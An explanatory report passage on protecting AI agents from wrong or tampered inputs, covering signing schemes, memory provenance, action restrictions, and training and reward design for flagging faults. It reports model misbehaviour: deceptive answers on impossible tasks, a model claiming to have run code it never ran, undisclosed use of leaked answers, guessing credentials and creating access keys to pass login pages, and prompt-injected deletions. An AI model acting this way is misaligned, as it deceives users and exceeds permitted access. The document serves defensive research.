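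Their reply is that a notice does not bind the agent, so a false one costs less than a wrongly blocked result. In the runs without faults, notices rescued five tasks and spoiled five. Whether the notices help overall then depends on π, the share of tasks that contain a fault. At the pessimistic ends of the two estimates, notices add 11.25 percentage points to the success rate on faulty tasks and take 5.26 from sound ones, so they help only if

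11.25π > 5.26(1 − π),

which requires faults in about 32% of tasks. At the central estimates, a gain of 17.2 points and no loss, they help at any rate of faults. Few deployed systems are likely to have faults in a third of their tasks, so the case for these notices depends on the harm to sound tasks being close to zero. Updating the rules after a format change is cheap, provided someone has sound runs in the new format to learn from.

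Ye and Lin recommend sending flagged runs to a person instead of blocking them automatically. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but someone must have time to review the flags. Blocking makes more sense when valid material almost never fails the check. For example, a lease with the wrong client number should be blocked before it reaches the agent, while an unfamiliar field in a database record may only need to be logged.

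## Proving where material came from and what it was issued for

A check that compares client numbers works only if the number on the returned document is genuine. An attacker who replaces the lease of Alder Court Dental Ltd with another file can also write client number 4417 on it, and the check will pass. A document's issuer can make such details hard to fake by attaching a cryptographic record that nobody else can produce or change without detection. The software around the agent can then test that record before the model reads the file.

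### Hashes, codes, signatures and chains

A **hash** is a short value that software computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If a file's hash matches one computed earlier, the file has not changed since. But anyone can compute a hash, so if an attacker replaces both the file and the stored hash, the replacement file will pass the check.

A **message authentication code** is a fingerprint computed from the content and a secret key that the issuer and the checker share. A correct code shows that someone with the key produced it and that the content has not changed since, but it does not show which key holder produced it.

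An issuer creates a **digital signature** with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this content.

A **sequence number** is a counter that increases with every message and is part of the signed content. A checker that stores the last number can detect a missing message. It can also detect a replay, in which an attacker resends an old message whose signature is still valid.

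A **hash chain** protects the order and completeness of a log. Each new hash covers the previous hash as well as the new entry:

Hₙ = hash(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Changing, inserting or removing an earlier entry changes every later hash, so a checker that has kept the latest one will notice, although the chain does not show that an entry was correct when someone added it.

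### A signed record for the lease

Suppose the firm's document system holds Alder Court Dental Ltd's lease, including the 2024 changes. Each time the agent requests a copy, the system signs a hash of the file. The harness can then verify that the file came from the document system and has not changed on the way. To show what the copy is for, the system adds more fields, including the client and the matter (a law firm's term for a single job).

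| Field | Example | What the harness compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 4417 | The client number that the lawyer entered when setting the job |
| Matter | 4417-12 | The matter that the lawyer entered |
| Document identifier | LEASE-0093 | The document in the request, if the request names one |
| Version | 2 | The firm's register of current versions |
| Hash | 7c1e… | A hash of the file that arrived |
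| Issuer | The firm's document system | A list of trusted issuers and their public keys |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:02 | The current time, to reject old responses |
| Request identifier | R-8051 | The request that is waiting for an answer |

The system signs all eight fields together. If it signed them separately, an attacker could combine the client number from one record with the hash from another, and both signatures would still be valid.

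The next table applies the record to five faults. The middle columns show what the harness does when the document system signs only the hash and when it signs all eight fields.

| What arrives | Signed hash only | All eight fields | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right lease, damaged after signing | Rejects it | Rejects it | Hash |
| The client's 2019 lease, without the 2024 changes | Accepts it | Rejects it | Version |
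| The genuine lease of Alder Court Dental Care Ltd | Accepts it | Rejects it | Client and matter |
| A forged lease | Rejects it | Rejects it | Signature, which does not fit the issuer's public key |
| The right lease, correctly issued, with a false rent | Accepts it | Accepts it | Nothing |

Checking only the signature would therefore let the other company's lease through, because the document system issued it and nobody has altered it. The harness rejects the lease only because its signed record lists a different client and matter from the lawyer's.

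The comparison has to start from something the lawyer entered. If the agent searches by name, picks the other company by mistake and requests its lease, everything will match if the harness takes the client number from the agent's request. The version check also needs outside information, because the signature on the 2019 lease stays valid after the parties change the terms. If the scanner misread the rent before the system computed the hash, the hash will match the misread file.

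The request identifier covers a different kind of mix-up, in which a sound response reaches the wrong request. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a similar binding for the messages between an agent and its model. A gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(q), H(c)⟩,

where s is the session, t the turn, H(q) a hash of the request and H(c) a hash of the tool call in the response. The receiving software recomputes b and accepts only an exact match. The scheme first converts the request and the call to a standard form, so that a harmless change of layout does not break the signature, and it caused no false rejections in the traffic tested. A binding like this could have exposed the crossed responses at ChatGPT and Vertex AI, as long as the signing took place before the point where they crossed. Like the call identifiers in Codex, it would not expose a bad search.

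Incomplete schemes can let many attacks through. In *Continuity*, Zheng and Yang (2026) simulated 2,560 attacks on a chain of programs that carries an agent's request to a final action. The attacks covered 32 kinds of fault, such as reusing an old permit or signing with the key of a program that had no authority over that step. The full design, which ties each value from an outside source to a specific user, task and field, let no harmful action through, while the strongest incomplete design let through 65.6% of the attacks. The full design also completed all 700 harmless tasks and escalated all 200 ambiguous ones. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, wrote both the design and the attacks. They present the results as a test of whether the rules work as specified, not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

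### Trusting the issuer, and files that nobody signed

No field in the record shows that the rent is false, because the issuer signed the file with the false figure in it. A second signature can help if the second signer checks the figures. In *Beyond the Document*, the producer and an approver both sign each package of professional work. The study confirmed that the hashes matched the files, but it did not test whether the signatures could be traced back to signers that a recipient should trust.

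Trusting an issuer also means trusting that nobody has stolen its key. The damage from a theft depends on what the key is for. In Zheng and Yang's design, someone who steals the key of one program in the middle of the chain can impersonate that program, but the later checks still apply. If the system accepts the stolen key as a source of authority, the thief can defeat every guarantee that depends on it.

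Most of the firm's leases will predate any signing scheme, so a harness that rejected unsigned files would leave the agent with little to read. The firm could sign its old files as it imports them into a new system, but those signatures would show only that the files have not changed since the import. Any earlier filing mistakes would remain.

### Signing an agent's whole history

A signed document can still sit among unsigned messages and tool returns. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signing to everything that happens in an agent's session, a design they call authenticated context. Every context belongs to a named user or agent, and only that owner can update it. The agent signs each tool call together with the context's current sequence number. Software in front of the tool checks the signature and the number, runs the tool and signs the result. The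 context's hash then advances:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and σ is the agent's signature on the call. If an attacker later slips the line "User is admin" into the history, or changes a rent that a tool returned an hour ago, the hashes no longer match. An attacker who resends an old signed call fails because its sequence number is out of date.

The ownership rule binds material to a person, which could keep text from a stranger's session out of the lawyer's. But it does not separate the two Alder Court companies, because the same lawyer's agent may legitimately read both leases. If a search returns the wrong lease, the tool still signs the result and the chain preserves the mistake.

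Rajagopalan and Rao report that their whole system, which also restricts what an agent may do, detected 100% of representative attacks in six categories, with no false positives and a slowdown of 1.8%. The 100% is hard to assess because they left the full evaluation details for a later version. They built the design on a platform from Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security. They say the design's biggest limitation is rule-writing, because the cryptography enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one.

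### Signed memories

Other schemes protect an agent's stored memory. Leong tested one in October 2026 in which every program that writes to memory attaches a message authentication code to each record. Software outside the model checks each record before it enters the context and drops any without a valid code. Each record also has a time limit and a single-use number.

The 750 bad records that this software rejected fell into five groups of 150: those with a code made with the wrong key, those whose content did not match the code, those that were 400 seconds old when the limit was 300, those that reused a number, and those with no code. The software makes these decisions by fixed rules, so the result shows that it works as designed. Leong warns against reading the result as an estimate of how the scheme would fare against an attacker who adapts. The October version of the paper corrected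 several headline results from its first version. A separate set of attacks found a bug in the time check, which accepted a record dated 600 seconds in the future because its calculated age was negative.

Leong also points out that signing memory protects only memory. An attacker can bypass the scheme by putting the same false text in a fake tool return, because nothing checks tool returns for a code. Every channel that brings in outside material therefore needs a check.

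A valid code does not make the content safe either. Leong tested records in which a legitimate program had signed an attacker's text asking the agent to delete files. The records correctly passed the check because their codes were valid. The agent deleted the files in 31 of the 42 trials where it had permission to do so.

Shared keys are particularly hard to manage securely because every program that writes to memory needs the key, and any program that has it can forge records in another's name. Leong's prototype has no way to replace or cancel keys. It also cannot detect deleted records, because each code covers a single record and the remaining records still pass verification.

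### Summaries that lose their source

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) addresses both problems. Each writer has its own private key, and a registry lists the public keys. A hash-based log keeps an entry for every record, and deleting a record adds a new entry without erasing the old one. Ouyang and Hou made the registry refuse duplicate registrations after realising that one could silently overwrite an existing key and let an attacker take over a writer's identity.

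MemLineage is mainly meant to deal with summaries. A document's signature is not valid for a summary of it, because the text is different. The agent can sign the summary, but that signature shows only that the agent wrote it. Suppose the Alder Court agent reads a stranger's email claiming that the landlord's bank details have changed, and saves a one-line note of the claim. A month later, the note has a valid signature, but nothing shows that it came from the email.

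MemLineage therefore stores a list of parents with each note, meaning the records that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent p has a weight w(p, c) from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new note c. Every record also has a label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from an outside source), and the new note takes the highest label among its influential parents:

label(c) = max { label(p) : w(p, c) > τ },

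where τ is a threshold that the developer sets. If the stranger's email has label 3 and a weight above τ, the note also gets label 3. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, software checks the labels of the notes behind it and can block the action or ask the user.

Ouyang and Hou compared three defences in a scripted test that always gives the same result:

| Attack on memory | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
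|---|---|---|---|
| A planted record without an accepted signature | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| A false record that the agent saves under its own signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Outside text that the agent summarises and then saves | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

They also ran the summary attack with real models. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 2 of 10 and none of 10, while GPT-5.2 never took the action under any defence. These results suggest that MemLineage helps, but there are too few trials to measure the benefit precisely.

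The weights are MemLineage's weak point. A second language model could estimate them, but its estimates may fall as the agent summarises its own summaries. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower than the one before, the fifth is about 0.22. If the threshold τ is 0.3, the fifth note has no influential parent, so MemLineage treats it as trusted. Giving every record in the context full weight avoids this, but it also labels notes as untrusted when they took nothing from the outside source.

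The labels also do little about honest mix-ups. The other company's lease comes from the firm's own files, so it can be fully trusted by this standard. So can a note that attributes the lease's rent to the wrong client.

Edits that follow a fixed rule are easier to handle than summaries, because software can check the change directly, while no simple rule can determine whether a summary, such as one of a lease, is correct. In one example from Zheng and Yang, a program replaces a merchant's short name with a bank account number before a payment. The program must attach a signed statement from a trusted directory that the name and the account belong together. A dishonest program could sign a payment to an attacker's account, but it could not produce a directory statement linking the merchant's name to that account. The same approach could cover a lookup of a client number.

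### Limiting what unverified material can decide

Because so much material has no signature, another approach is to let the agent read unsigned material but restrict what that material can determine. Voting across passages limits how much a few altered passages can change an answer. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) instead limits which parts of an action unverified text can set.

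The design, called CXI for short, sorts the fields of every tool call. Protected fields determine what the action does, such as which tool runs, who receives a payment or whether somebody has approved it. Other fields hold text that the tool merely stores or displays. Unverified text can go into the second kind freely. It can reach a protected field only as a typed release, which is a narrow value, such as a file path, that trusted code has checked and approved for that one field:

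W ↛ X unless W → D → X,

where W is unverified material, X a protected field and D a typed release. The software also checks the exact effect of a file change or a command, and it issues a permit that works for one action only.

In the lease example, the document to amend would be a protected field. The agent could propose a document from its search results, but trusted code would release the document's identifier only if the firm's register listed it under client 4417. This would stop the agent from amending the other company's lease, even if no document had a signature. Like CaMeL, it would not stop the agent from copying a false rent into a memo.

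When four openly available models had to choose between an authorised action and one that used raw, unverified text, they chose the unauthorised action in 196 of 300 cases. A prompt explaining the rules reduced that number to 67.

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and email while attackers plant commands in the data. Agents completed 199 tasks safely in 720 episodes, but those episodes cover six test conditions, so the figures don't give a completion rate for CXI. In the conditions that used the full check on effects, the software allowed 204 actions, none of which contained an unauthorised field, effect or call.

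A second test, with 400 episodes of work on code repositories, gives a clearer picture of the cost. Again no unauthorised action got through:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| Software could not read the model's output | 73 |
| The proposed change had no authorisation | 61 |
| The authorised change ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

The agent therefore finished 58% of the tasks. Lack of authorisation accounts for at most 15% of episodes, and some of those refusals may have been right. The software rejects anything its rules do not authorise, which makes the absence of unauthorised actions less surprising. The tests do provide evidence that the software applied those rules correctly.

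Someone still has to write the rules. The study's rules covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, of which 85 were protected. The first review found 18 problems, nine of them serious. They included released values with no limit on where they could go, and approvals that the rules accepted in ordinary language. A law firm would need to do similar work for every tool its agent can use to change something.

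### What files, protocols and vendors offer now

The most established standard is C2PA's, which covers files. It defines Content Credentials, signed records of how a file was made and edited. According to Rajagopalan and Rao, Google, OpenAI and Adobe adopted version 2.1 in 2024, but AI systems use the standard to sign a model's outputs, not to check its inputs. A harness could check the credentials on an incoming scan, but it could catch a mix-up only if the issuer had also recorded which client and matter the scan was for.

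Tool returns have less protection. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reports that the July 28, 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to connect several calls now issues an identifier, called a handle, which the agent sends back as an ordinary tool input. The handle is not a signature, and an agent could send the wrong one. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* describes an addition that helps with stale material: a server that returns a file or other resource also states how long the client may keep using its copy. That period is the server's estimate, and a lease could change before the period ends.

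The core protocol does not sign messages, but several proposals would add signatures around it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed messages with protection against replay. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), also a draft, specifies a gateway that signs messages and scans tool responses. The IETF's narrower *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) describes receipts that record which tool an agent asked to use, what the system decided and when, but leave out the raw request. Such a receipt could prove that the system allowed a search of the lease files, but not which company the search was for.

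Signing is more developed in online shopping, where a forged message can cost money directly. UCP's *Message Signatures* uses an existing web standard to specify signatures for a protocol that lets agents make purchases. The signatures protect against impersonation, changes in transit and replay, including sending a captured message to a different address.

AI vendors' signatures mostly cover what the model writes. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the documentation of four vendors as of May 2026. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs both reasoning and tool calls. When the customer's software sends this material back on the next turn, the vendor can confirm that its model produced it. Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks the format of tool calls but does not sign them, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps audit logs without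 signing individual calls.

These signatures protect the agent's request to a tool and the reasoning behind it, but not the tool's reply, which is where the wrong lease arrives. None of the four vendors offers cryptographic proof of origin for retrieved documents. Their systems can attach citations, but the model generates them. Research systems have a similar gap. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works for their survey of agent traces and found little reporting of tamper-evident records. A firm that wants the signed lease record would therefore need its own document system to issue it and its own harness to check it.

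## Training agents to notice, and how far it has worked

Most files that agents read carry no signature, so the model itself often has to notice and report a fault. The clearest evidence that training can help comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. When OpenAI then tested the model with questions about charts that had been removed, it gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model.

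### Rewarding an admission of failure

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can teach a model to bluff if the grading doesn't distinguish real answers from convincing inventions, because a guess sometimes gets full marks while "I can't see the chart" gets none. OpenAI lists such graders among the possible causes of deception, which it defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For example, o3's answers sometimes described tasks as finished when they were not.

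OpenAI built impossible tasks in three areas where earlier reasoning models had bluffed most. Some were coding jobs with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as a missing network connection. Others needed a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. In the third group, OpenAI removed something important from the request, such as an image the user had asked about.

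| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, without the charts | Deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken browsing tools | Deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions | Share on which the model rightly declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

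In the coding test, gpt-5-thinking deceived less often than o3 with 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. A monitoring program that reads the models' written reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. In a separate check on internal examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The 4.8% and 2.1% rates combine many kinds of deception, some minor, so they don't measure how often either model covered up a missing file.

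### What the comparison with o3 cannot isolate

The two models differ in much more than this training. OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 models to browse more effectively, to make fewer factual errors and to flatter users less. Any of these changes could have reduced deception. To isolate the effect of the impossible tasks, OpenAI would have to train two copies of one model, only one of them on those tasks, and give both the same tests.

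The results suggest that the impossible tasks mattered, since a general gain in honesty would probably have been more even across tests. Deception fell by about 90% in the test without charts, 82% in the one with broken tools and 64% in coding, all of which closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, which resembles it less, the share of questions that the model wrongly tried to answer fell only from 56% to 47%.

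Broader improvements could also explain part of the drop in deception, though other results in the card are mixed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers 40% of the time without web access, compared with 46% for o3, a much smaller change than the fall from 87% to 9%. But in ordinary conversations with browsing enabled, the share of factual claims containing an error fell by 65%.

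If the impossible tasks caused the improvement, the uneven results suggest that it was partly limited to the kinds of fault included in the training. For example, a lawyer's agent that has learned to report a missing lease may not have learned to speak up when it is given the wrong lease.

None of the four scores measures false alarms. A model that answered every question with "I can't see the chart" would get a perfect result in the first test, because every chart was missing. Repeating the questions with the charts restored would show whether gpt-5-thinking ever answers that it can't see a chart it was given.

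Later OpenAI system cards still cover deception, and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, has a section on it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tested for the deceptive behaviours discussed in the GPT-5 card and two more it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. One is asking the user for unnecessary confirmation. A developer who trains an agent to raise doubts has to watch for this habit, because the lawyer won't want to confirm the client's name before every edit.

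### Attachments that were never attached

Anthropic has tested for a similar failure, which it calls input hallucination. For example, if the lawyer writes "amend the attached lease" but forgets to attach it, a model that describes the lease's clauses anyway has hallucinated the input.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in one set ask for work that needs tools the model lacks, such as running code or querying a database. Prompts in the other refer to missing attachments or contain an unfilled placeholder where the material should be. The summary reports that Mythos Preview answered without hallucinating 84.8% of the time, which means about one answer in seven still contained something invented.

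Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, does not include these prompt sets in its honesty tests. It instead measures input hallucination in an automated audit. One model runs the model under test through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores its behaviour on several dozen measures. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models.

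The audit defines the failure more broadly, as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages. It also scores sessions that have little to do with this behaviour, so Anthropic recommends using the scores mainly to compare models. Because the methods differ, an audit score can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 84.8% or used to extend the earlier trend, although the newer model appears to do better.

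One example in the card suggests that some of these failures happen after the model has noticed the problem. In a chat where it could not run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It then reported that one version had won decisively "in my runs", although it had run nothing. Anthropic used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into written descriptions, and the descriptions at those words indicated that the model had never run the game.

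Such descriptions may be wrong, and this is a single case. If this description is right, the model had the information it needed but left it out of its reply. OpenAI's training seems well suited to such failures, because it rewards a model for reporting problems it can already detect.

### An accurate reading of the wrong lease

A silent fault, such as the wrong company's lease, gives the agent no signal that something is wrong, unlike a missing attachment or an error code. An agent that describes that lease accurately has not hallucinated its input, and if it truthfully reports what it read and did, it has not been deceptive by OpenAI's definition. It could therefore get a perfect score on both companies' tests and still amend the wrong lease.

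The training might carry over because a model that has learned not to bluff may also speak up when it doubts a document. The modest gain on AbstentionBench fits this, since many badly posed questions are complete but have a faulty premise. But an agent can only admit a problem it has noticed. Rewarding admissions changes how a model handles the doubts it already has, and may do little to help it notice more problems.

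The evidence so far only weakly favours the second argument. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, noticed just 28% of the plausible but wrong values in the RITE experiments. That result can't show how much the earlier training contributed, because the experiments didn't include a version of the model without that training.

The Mythos 5.1 card also describes a related test. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same software package, and checked whether models that used the solution told the user where it came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. The rate was higher for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. It was lower for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, but the differences between these three and Mythos 5.1 could be due to chance.

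This test measures whether a model mentions that its material came from somewhere unexpected. It doesn't test whether the model notices faulty inputs, because the leaked answers were correct. Newer Claude models have not steadily improved on it, even though Mythos 5.1 is more honest than its predecessors, by Anthropic's other measures, about the contents of its inputs and whether it has finished a task. Reporting where an answer came from therefore seems to need separate training.

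### Tasks that rewarded a guess

Training can also accidentally reward the wrong behavior. Some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks had it operate a simulated computer through the screen. In a small fraction of them, a login page appeared but the instructions contained no username or password. A model that asked for them could not finish, while one that guessed common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123" sometimes got in and earned the reward. In more extreme cases, models created new access keys to get past the page.

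Anthropic noticed this during training and built a test from other simulated computers that did not have the problem. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted something more serious in about 20% of runs. The training tasks probably contributed to this behaviour, but the test can't show how much, because all the models behaved the same way and the test included no model trained without such tasks.

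Anthropic then reviewed all its training environments for computer use. About half rewarded hacking or left an opening for it, and the company removed these until it could improve them. It also added tasks that discourage hacking. Earlier checks had missed the openings partly because they relied on older, less capable models.

Login pages and missing leases pose the same problem for training. If a training task omits the lease by mistake and its grader accepts any plausible amendment, a model that asks for the lease scores nothing. OpenAI's impossible tasks work because their graders account for the impossibility. In a large collection, other tasks will be impossible by accident, and those reward the model for answering anyway instead of reporting the problem.

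### Practice with broken tools and bad passages

When an agent only admits that a tool failed, the user still lacks the document they needed. *PALADIN* (2025) trains agents to continue after a tool fails. It uses more than 50,000 examples of tool use in which the researchers injected failures, such as timeouts, and showed how to recover. The trained agents had a recovery rate of 89.86%, compared with 23.75% for an ordinary agent.

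The two agents differed in more than their training. When PALADIN's agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar case in a collection of more than 55 known failures and follows its recovery step. This helps when agents notice a fault but handle it badly, as with the missing tools in Kraishan's experiments. But the lookup starts only after the agent detects an error, so it can't help with a silent fault that the agent has missed.

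Work on retrieval comes closer to the problem of the wrong lease, because an irrelevant passage arrives without an error message. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues trained models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. A thousand examples were enough to teach a model to ignore irrelevant passages while still using relevant ones well, but this training does not teach it to report the irrelevant ones.

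*RbFT* (2025) trains a model both to identify defective documents among search results and to extract what is useful despite the defects. The trained models handled poor search results better. Of the two tasks, detection is more relevant to a context integrity check, but it is easier to decide that a passage is false or off-topic than to notice that a valid lease belongs to a different company with almost the same name.

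These methods all depend on what the researchers chose to include in training. The simplest way to extend them to documents that don't belong to the task would be to train on such documents, but then the reward also has to cover cases where the document does belong.

### A reward that teaches an agent to flag everything

Suppose a developer trains the Alder Court agent on 100 jobs, giving it the client's lease in 50 and the other company's lease in the other 50. The table compares two ways of awarding points, assuming that the agent does the work correctly whenever it has the right lease and doesn't interrupt the job with a flag.

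| What the agent does | One point for each correct flag | One point for each correct flag and each sound job finished without interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Never flags a lease | 0 | 50 |
| Flags every lease | 50 | 50 |
| Flags 80% of wrong leases and 10% of right ones | 40 | 85 |

If an agent earns points only for correct flags, its best strategy is to flag every lease without reading it. A careful agent scores lower, so training would make the agent less selective. If the agent also earns points for leaving sound jobs unflagged, any strategy that ignores the lease's contents averages 50 points, whether it flags every lease, none or a random half. The agent can then score higher only by telling the leases apart.

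The size of the two rewards also determines how suspicious the agent has to be before it speaks up. Let a be the points for a correct flag, s the points for finishing a sound job without interruption, and p the probability that the lease is wrong, given what the agent has read. Flagging earns pa on average and continuing earns (1 − p)s, so flagging pays when

p > s / (a + s).

If the reward for correctly flagging a wrong lease equals the reward for finishing the job with the right one, the agent should flag any lease that is more likely wrong than right. If finishing the job with the right lease earns three times as much reward as a correct flag, the agent should flag only when the probability that the lease is wrong exceeds 75%.

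The mix of training jobs affects p. Suppose the agent spots an oddity that is five times as common in wrong leases as in right ones. In training, where half the leases are wrong, a lease with this oddity is wrong 83% of the time. At the law firm, if only one lease in 100 is wrong, a lease with the same oddity is wrong about 5% of the time. An agent that carries over its expectations from training would interrupt the lawyer far too often. To counter this, the developer could make sound jobs more common towards the end of training, or increase their reward.

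Rewards for answering questions raise a similar problem. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model a positive reward for a correct answer, a negative one for a wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. The model therefore has a reason to decline when it is likely to be wrong, but it can't do well by declining everything. This method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, in tests with and without retrieved documents.

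A single total can still hide a change in behaviour. Anthropic scores one factual test in a similar way, subtracting wrong answers from right ones and counting abstentions as zero. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, but their net scores were too close to tell apart. A developer who trains an agent to flag faults should therefore record correct flags and false alarms separately, even if the reward combines them.

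### A proposed way to train for mix-ups

These pieces suggest a training method for silent faults. The combination is a proposal, and none of the studies described here has tested it.

Each job would appear as a matched pair, with the same request, tools and other files in both versions and only the input under test changed. For example, the search would return the lease of Alder Court Dental Ltd in one version and that of Alder Court Dental Care Ltd in the other. Other pairs would use an outdated version, a misread rent or a page that an attacker has altered. Because everything else matches, the agent couldn't earn points by learning that certain kinds of job tend to contain faults.

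Every faulty version needs some evidence of the fault that the agent could find, either in its context or with a tool it can call. If the rent is wrong and nothing available contradicts it, a reward for flagging it teaches the agent to be suspicious at random. The developer should leave such cases out of training and rely on other safeguards for them.

Training should also include the faults during ordinary work, without telling the agent to look for them. Agents do better when asked directly whether a document applies than when working on a longer task, so training only on the direct question may not help them notice faults during longer tasks.

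The agent would get a point for a flag only if the flag identified the fault. It would get the point for "This lease names Alder Court Dental Care Ltd, but the client is Alder Court Dental Ltd", but not for "please verify this document". The software that swapped the leases has a record of the swap and can check the flag against it, so less of the scoring depends on a grader that the agent might learn to fool.

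If the agent can find the right lease, it should do so, finish the job and mention the swap. That outcome should earn the same reward as a job with no fault, and stopping to ask should earn somewhat less if the agent could have found the right lease. Giving extra reward for finding and repairing a fault would be risky, because an agent that controls its own searches could deliberately open the wrong lease and then be rewarded for noticing.

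When the inputs are sound, the agent would get its full reward only if it finished the work without interrupting unnecessarily. A short note in a log could carry a smaller penalty than a question to the lawyer, since it doesn't stop the job. It should still carry some penalty, or the agent will fill the log with warnings about every file.

An agent might learn to notice only the faults it was trained on. The rules in *Outcome Monitors* did much worse on faults from a new source, and a trained model could show the same weakness. To check for this, a developer might keep some kinds of fault out of training, for example by training on documents for the wrong company and misread digits, then testing on outdated versions and missing pages. The test should also include kinds of document absent from training, such as invoices or medical records.

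An agent can learn to detect faults from traces of how the developer created them. If the software that swaps in wrong leases saves each one with today's date, the agent can learn to check the date and ignore the company name. Anthropic's experience suggests having the strongest available model search for such shortcuts before training begins. The model should also check the supposedly sound half for accidental faults, since training would penalise the agent for correctly flagging them.

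Agents may also learn to recognise the training setting. In the environments that Anthropic uses to train for alignment and honesty, Mythos 5.1's written reasoning referred to a grader in around 5% of episodes at the end of training. An agent could learn to check names only when it suspects a test. Training on copies of real jobs, including the clutter in their folders, would make tests harder to distinguish from real work.

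A developer could find out what the matched pairs add by comparing three copies of the same model. One would get no special training, one would train on missing leases, as OpenAI's model did on missing images, and one would train on swapped leases. Testing all three on new mix-ups and on correct documents would show whether learning to admit that a file is missing helps an agent notice that a file is wrong.

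## How to measure whether a check is worth having

A check that catches most faults can still be useless if nearly all its warnings are false. In Kraishan's experiments, agents flagged 58.8% of plausible wrong values, but they also flagged 26.8% of results from successful calls. Whether such a flag is worth acting on depends on how common faults are, and faults are probably much rarer in most working systems than in an experiment.

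### What a flag is worth when faults are rare

Suppose that 1% of the tool returns a law firm's agent reads are faulty, and that the agent flags faulty and sound returns at the rates above. Out of 10,000 returns:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 59 | 2,653 | 2,712 |

Only 59 of the 2,712 flags, about 2%, point to a real fault. If π is the share of returns that are faulty, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

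share of flags that are right = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

= (0.01 × 0.588) / (0.01 × 0.588 + 0.99 × 0.268) ≈ 0.022.

Some of the 26.8% may be legitimate remarks about the task. The figure excludes fault-free runs in which the call returned a genuine error, such as a refused login, and agents rightly mentioned 90% of those. But a successful call can also return bad news, such as that the flight the user wants is full, and the judge model recorded only whether the agent treated the result as a problem. If half of the remarks were legitimate, about 4% of the flags would be right.

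The same formula shows how much a flag should change anyone's mind:

odds of a fault after a flag = odds before × H/F

For Kraishan's agents, H/F is 2.2, so a flag raises the odds from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 45. The language models that look for faulty citations in *HALLMARK* (2026) do about as well. When 2% of citations are faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are right, which implies a ratio of about 2. A detector of planted commands in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) has a ratio of about 75. Its flags are right 89% of the time when one input in 10 contains an attack, 43% when one in 100 does, and 7% when one in 1,000 does. Comparing client numbers could have an even higher ratio, because the right lease almost never carries the wrong number.

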